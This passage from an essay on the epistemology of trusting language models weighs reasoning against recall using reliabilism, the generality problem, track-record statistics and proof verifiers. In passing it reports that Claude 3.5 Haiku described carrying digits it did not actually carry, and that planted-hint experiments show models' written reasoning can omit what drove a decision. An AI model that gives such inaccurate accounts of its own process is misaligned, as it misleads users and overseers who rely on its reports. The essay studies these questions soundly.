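Turing doesn't seem to have accepted premise 3 either. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Rapaport agrees with Turing that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a machine to be intelligent, but adds that passing a Turing Test has no bearing on the social and moral problems of taking a model's output at face value.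 Someone who accepts the AI summary at the top of a Google search has treated it like a knowledgeable person's reply, whether or not they would call the software intelligent, and they still need a reason to believe it.

Premise 2 has a different origin, the distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between the context of discovery and the context of justification. In its popular form, the distinction means that psychologists may study how a scientist came up with a hypothesis, while philosophers should consider only the evidence for it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists have never had to assess the daydream to evaluate the structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, however, Reichenbach himself thought that philosophers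 should also describe scientists' thinking, reconstructed so that they could analyse its logic.

The view that an idea's merit doesn't depend on its origin became widespread only in the 19th century. Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton had both thought that a good method helped to establish a claim as well as produce it. We still reason this way when we accept a laboratory result because the technician followed the protocol.

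Of the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed in 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI comes closest to the modern argument. He said he and his colleagues were "trying to be useful", and that it was more productive to talk about what the models can do. He was stating a preference about what to discuss, and didn't say that process is irrelevant. In the same interview he made a strong claim about process, that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a human would. When the reporter asked whether Lean might have helped produce the proof, he replied that people don't use Lean when they reason.

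Kambhampati wants an external program to certify every plan, so as an engineer he accepts premise 2 and something like the weak conclusion. But he rejects the strong conclusion as a scientist. He wrote in Communications of the ACM that he wanted to know whether models actually reason, not whether they can fake it by answering from memory, and he told Quanta Magazine that scientists have to understand what a system does and what it can't do.

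### What people want besides a correct answer

Premise 1 is true of a driver who wants the quickest route home, but less obviously true of a pupil who wants to learn long multiplication or a patient deciding whether to have an operation. In *AI's Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse*, James Zou, who works on biomedical data at Stanford, told IEEE Spectrum that the "how" matters more as AI systems turn from tools into agents. When people use a model as a tutor, counsellor or clinician, he said, the whole conversation matters as well as the final answer.

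A defender of the argument can reply that an explanation is also an output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but researchers found that it hadn't done this. The explanation misdescribed what Claude did, but a pupil could still learn to add from it. We could therefore widen premise 1 to say that users need correct answers and good explanations, without adding any requirement about how the model produces them.

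This reply fails when someone needs to know the actual reason for a decision. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, and the model turns down an applicant who suspects that her postcode counted against her. The bank then gives a sound argument that her income is too low for the loan. That may justify the refusal, but it doesn't tell her whether the model would have approved someone with the same income and a different address. The model's written reasoning may not tell her either, since experiments with planted hints have shown that such reasoning can leave out what influenced the decision.

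*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of a claim, so that users feel they have an answer without having judged it. This is a real loss of understanding, but it concerns the user's thinking rather than the model's. A student who copies an essay learns equally little whether its author reasoned or recited. Mathematicians who want to understand the unit distance proof would have to study it even if they knew exactly how OpenAI's model had found it.

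Credit does depend on where an answer came from. The referees who passed ProofCouncil's adaptation of Richard Schwartz's Möbius band proof still wanted it to credit him. The ten Erdős solutions that GPT-5 turned up were real, but other people had found them first. Even if every proof is sound, anyone who wants to know what AI systems have contributed to mathematics has to ask how they arrived at those proofs.

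Premise 1 therefore holds for many uses, but not all. That would be enough for the weak conclusion if the other premises were true.

### Answers that nobody can fully check

Premise 2 seems right, though its scope is limited. Once Lean has accepted a proof of a correctly formalised statement, learning that the model copied the proof from a forgotten paper wouldn't make the theorem any less certain.

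Our confidence in Lean, however, comes from knowing how it works, not from trying it on a few hundred theorems. Logicians have good reasons to think that its fixed rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. We can ignore the model's process, which nobody understands very well, only because experts understand how Lean checks proofs.

Most answers have no such verifier. No program can reliably separate accurate summaries of a meeting from inaccurate ones, or good advice about a lease from bad. People have to check such answers themselves, and often they don't. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that companies have made models more accurate by having them draw on relevant documents, but that mistakes remain and the products still encourage people to assume a polished answer is correct. In May the New York Times found several invented or misattributed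 quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality.

A reader can usually check a quotation by finding the source or asking the person quoted, but Axios notes that checking can use up the hours that the tool saved. Suppose an analyst needs three hours to write a report, and a model can write it in five minutes. If the report makes 40 factual claims and each takes four minutes to check, checking them all takes 160 minutes, and the analyst has saved 15 minutes.

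The analyst will be tempted to check only some of them. If two of the 40 claims are wrong and she checks ten at random, the chance that she misses both errors is

(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 56%

She has saved more than two hours, but her confidence in the 30 unchecked claims depends partly on how reliable she thinks the model is. Premise 2 doesn't cover those claims, because it applies only to answers that have passed a sound check.

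Tracing a claim to its source can also be the main way to check it. A reader can do little else to check a claim about what a paper found. *Although Powerful, it’s not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) studied the difficulties academic researchers have in verifying language models' output. It found that models often made it hard to see which sources an answer used, and that answers weren't always faithful to those sources.

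Recall is also better than composition when a model gives a quotation. A reader wants the words the person said, so a model that composes a plausible sentence in the person's style has failed, however much skill that took. A user who knew that a model had retrieved a quotation from a document, instead of composing it, would have more reason to believe it.

### What premise 3 would also rule out

If "settle" means "prove", premise 3 is true, because Block's machine shows that no finite set of answers entails a particular process. But scientists rarely prove anything in that sense, and tests can provide strong evidence against particular explanations. For example, a pure lookup table that could hold an hour's conversation would be far too large to build, and a wrong answer that matches a memorised one is good evidence of recall. Tests are much worse at distinguishing reasoning from a large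 collection of good shortcuts, so premise 3 is closer to the truth in that case.

Premise 3 also applies only to behavioural tests. Researchers who can change a model's internal activity have better evidence, but so far it mostly covers short, simple questions, and most users have no access to it.

Taken strictly, the premise undermines the conclusion it is meant to support, because no finite set of answers entails that a model's next answer will be correct. A program could answer every question correctly until the end of the year and every question wrongly after that, and no test before then would distinguish it from a reliable one. Someone who won't draw conclusions about process because a strange machine could have given the same answers should be just as unwilling to draw conclusions about reliability. If ordinary evidence is good enough for conclusions about reliability, it should also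 be good enough for conclusions about process.

A defender might reply that everyone can eventually see whether predictions about reliability come true, whereas two processes that always give the same answers never visibly differ. This is a good reply if the processes would agree on every possible question. Recall and reasoning usually wouldn't, because recall doesn't help with questions whose answers aren't stored.

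Our inability to answer a question also doesn't show that the answer makes no difference. A doctor who can't tell which of two infections a patient has may prescribe a drug that works against both, without concluding that it doesn't matter which one it is. The best case for the weak conclusion is probably that an external verifier, like the drug, works either way, so it is a sensible safeguard for someone who doesn't know whether the model reasons or recalls.

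### Three hundred correct answers

Without a sound verifier, a user who wants to rely on a model's answers has to go by its track record. Suppose she checks 300 of its answers carefully and all of them are correct. If the model's true error rate is p, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

| True error rate | Chance of 300 correct answers out of 300 |
|---|---|
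| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A perfect record would be quite likely if the model made one mistake in a thousand answers, and very unlikely if it made one in fifty. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at the error rate that would give the observed result only 5% of the time. After n correct answers and no failures, that rate is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

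p ≈ 3/n

This shortcut is called the rule of three. After 300 passes and no failures, the user can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Limits set this way will be wrong at most about one time in 20.

Under this rule, a track record builds slowly. To be equally confident that the model makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 answers, she needs 30,000 correct answers in a row. One failure among her 300 answers would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%. An error rate just under 1% is still high for some purposes, since a service that gives 10,000 answers a day could give nearly a hundred wrong ones.

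Her checks also have to be independent of the model. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she concludes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and counts this as a success for the gauge. After many such successes, she decides that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank. A user who asks a model whether its own last answer was right, and counts every "yes" as a pass, makes much the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes one diagnosis of Roxanne's error, which is that her investigation could never have counted against the gauge.

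A user can therefore build a track record only where she can check at least a sample of the answers some other way. This is fairly easy for arithmetic, possible for quotations, and much harder for advice whose results appear years later or not at all.

Most importantly, the limit of 1% applies only to questions like the 300 she checked. Strictly, the rule assumes she chose them at random from the same population as her future questions. It also assumes that the model stays the same, but companies often update their models, so a record from March may be weak evidence about the version that answers in November.

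### When is a reliable source enough?

Process reliabilism is a philosophical theory about when it is reasonable to rely on a source without knowing its reasons. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. On his account, perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs, while guesswork and wishful thinking do not. Since memory counts as a reliable process, a reliabilist has no objection to recall as such.

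*Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the theory to computers as computational reliabilism. On this account, someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can explain how it produced that output. This seems to be what the argument for soundness needs, but reliability here means a propensity, or tendency, to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up. The 300 correct answers are only evidence of such a tendency.

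Process also matters in Goldman's theory. In one of his examples, Arthur justifiably believes two things that together imply a third, but he believes the third only because he hopes it is true. He had a good argument available, but it played no part in his forming the belief, so on Goldman's theory the belief isn't justified. A reliabilist doesn't require Arthur to be able to describe his reasoning, but does require a reliable process to have produced his belief.

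Other philosophers think that reliability isn't enough. Laurence BonJour imagined a clairvoyant called Norman, who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. His power is perfectly reliable, and one day it makes him believe that the President is in New York, but most people feel that he isn't justified in believing this. A person who accepts everything a chatbot tells her, without having checked its answers or heard whether it is reliable, is in a similar position even if the chatbot is very reliable.

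Some reliabilists answer that we judge beliefs using mental lists of trustworthy and untrustworthy processes, based on their track records. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the untrustworthy list, so we disapprove of Norman's belief even when we are told that his power works. Internalists go further and require a justified thinker to have access to the reasons for a belief. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends this position. It argues that people who can reflect on their reasons have a standard they can apply to any problem, instead of depending on some reliable process to reach the truth. It also argues that such reflection explains how human knowledge accumulates, which reliability alone can't explain.

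The two sides may differ little in practice for a user. Once she has checked 300 of the model's answers, she can state and examine a reason for trusting it, as Norman could not. An internalist could accept that as a reason to believe the next answer, although the user still wouldn't know why that answer is true. But both sides then need to say what the 300 answers are a record of.

### The generality problem

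Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that this question has no satisfactory answer. In their example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. She is plainly justified. Reliabilism explains this by saying that a reliable process caused her belief. But the particular series of events in her eyes and brain happened only once, and something that happens once has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and Smith's belief came from a process of many types:

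- forming a belief by sight
- judging the species of a tree from the shape of its leaves
- forming a belief indoors, in the daytime
- identifying the species of a tree that is behind a solid object

The last description is accurate, because the solid object is the window, though it sounds like a process that would often lead to error. These types have very different success rates, so we can't apply the theory to Smith until somebody says which type counts. Conee and Feldman call the theory "radically incomplete" until then. They also reject choosing a type case by case to fit our intuitions. That would be like explaining a horse's win by saying it was "the suitable type" of horse, after using the results to decide which types are suitable. They consider proposals based on common sense, science and context, and conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

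A user faces the same problem when deciding what a model's track record covers. Suppose a law firm has checked 1,000 of a model's answers and now wants to ask it about the contract of a cook on a foreign-registered ship.

| Description of the new question | Answers checked | Errors | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal question | 1,000 | 20 | About 2% wrong |
| A question about employment law | 300 | 0 | Probably under 1% wrong |
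| A question about employment abroad | 10 | 0 | Probably under 26% wrong |
| A question about employment at sea | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Every row describes the question correctly, but each supports a different degree of trust. Narrower descriptions fit the question better but cover fewer checked answers. The narrowest possible description fits only this question, so the model's success rate on it will be either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until they have the answer.

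The firm's problem is easier than the philosophers' in one respect. Conee and Feldman want a principled rule that determines whether any belief is justified, while the firm only has to make a sensible prediction, which can be approximate and corrected later. But the firm still needs some idea of which differences between questions affect the model.

That depends on how the model produces its answers. If it mostly recalls stock answers to questions that people often discuss online, the question about the ship's cook belongs with rare questions from every area of law, and the 300 successes in employment law may be a poor guide to how the model will handle it. If the model works from statutes that the firm pastes into the prompt, it matters less how often people have discussed the question. The firm should then ask how many rules the model will have to combine, and whether the checked questions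 required as many.

Adding two-digit numbers is a cleaner example. Two models could each get three hundred sums right, one by carrying, as schoolchildren do, and the other by combining a rough estimate with the last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Only the first could go on to add ten-digit numbers without writing out its working.

Questions that look alike to a person may also differ for the model, as the genuine riddles and their look-alikes did for Claude Opus 4.6. A user who treated the two as similar would have been badly wrong about the look-alikes.

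Some attempts to solve the philosophical problem reach the same conclusion. James Beebe proposed in 2004 that the relevant type is the procedure the mind uses to process the information. In 2019 Jack Lyons added the conditions that affect how well the procedure works, such as the lighting when Smith looks at the tree. For a language model, this would mean finding out what procedure it uses and which features of a question interfere with it, which is the question of process that the argument recommends dropping.

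Goldman's more recent reply gives the argument more support. In its example, Geraldine makes more than 80% of her basketball shots, using roughly the same technique each time. Her friend Henry can conclude that her technique is fairly reliable, although he couldn't describe it in any detail. People do judge reliability this way, and they are often right. But Henry can see that Geraldine's technique stays much the same, whereas someone who reads a model's answers can't see whether its method does. Henry's evidence also covers only shots like those he has seen, so he would be rash to assume that she is as reliable from twice the distance.

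Ordinary ways of classifying processes help even less. Erik Olsson suggests that people tend to choose a moderately general description, and would say that Smith knows about the tree by "vision". In experiments by Martin Jönsson, people largely agreed on which verb described how a character had reached a conclusion. For an answer from a language model, the corresponding description might be "I asked a chatbot", which covers both a question about 7 × 8 and a request for legal advice.

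A defender of the argument can reply that the firm should ignore process and test the model on maritime contracts. In this case that may well be the best advice. But questions can vary in unlimited ways, and nobody can test 300 examples of each variation. The firm might have tested contracts in different fonts, or with employees of different ages, before it thought of testing maritime ones. A hypothesis about process suggests which differences are worth testing, and the results then test the hypothesis.

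### The right answer for the right reason

Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that how much process matters depends on the case. She gave the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which relies on complicated statistical associations that nobody has identified but that seem to work. If language models could do as much for mathematics, people might reasonably use them without understanding them and just verify the results.

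AlphaFold also does only one kind of job, so it is easier to say what its track record covers. A language model may have to check a proof, plan a holiday and interpret a blood test, and success at one is weak evidence that it will succeed at the others.

Mitchell also said that people want "the right answer for the right reason", because they want to be able to trust these systems. The pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes shows why. If a teacher set only fractions on which the trick works, the pupil would get every answer right. The teacher objects to the trick because she can tell from the working, without setting other fractions, that it will fail on some of them. On this reading, Mitchell is interested in reasons mainly because they affect answers that nobody has checked yet, so someone who wants only correct answers should be interested in them too.

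Tal Linzen wants an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anybody calls this reasoning. Drew McDermott made a related point in a 1976 paper that the Quanta essay quotes. He warned that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND may mislead people, especially himself. McDermott said the researcher should call it G0034 instead and see whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

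Linzen's standard doesn't require calling the process "reasoning", but the process still matters. A table that contained every product the examiner asked for would give correct answers without applying a multiplication algorithm. The algorithm has the advantage of also working on numbers outside the table. Linzen and Mitchell want much the same thing in that respect, and neither supports the strong conclusion.

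His standard works best for tasks with a known, suitable algorithm, such as the Tower of Hanoi. It is harder to apply to advice for a friend, or to the unit distance problem, where no known algorithm would have led to the proof. In both cases, the user has to rely on checking the result or on a track record that may not cover the task.

Developers who care only about sound answers have a further reason to study process, because if they are wrong about why a method works, they are likely to improve the wrong part of it. Pradeep Dasigi, who helped to train open reasoning models at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Quanta Magazine that by taking reasoning traces too seriously, "we may be leaving some opportunities unexplored". Kambhampati, more harshly, compares belief in the meaning of traces to belief in the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light.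 The engineering point doesn't depend on that comparison. If traces help partly because they give a model more computation before it answers, training it to write tidy, human-looking steps may not be the best way to make its answers more accurate.
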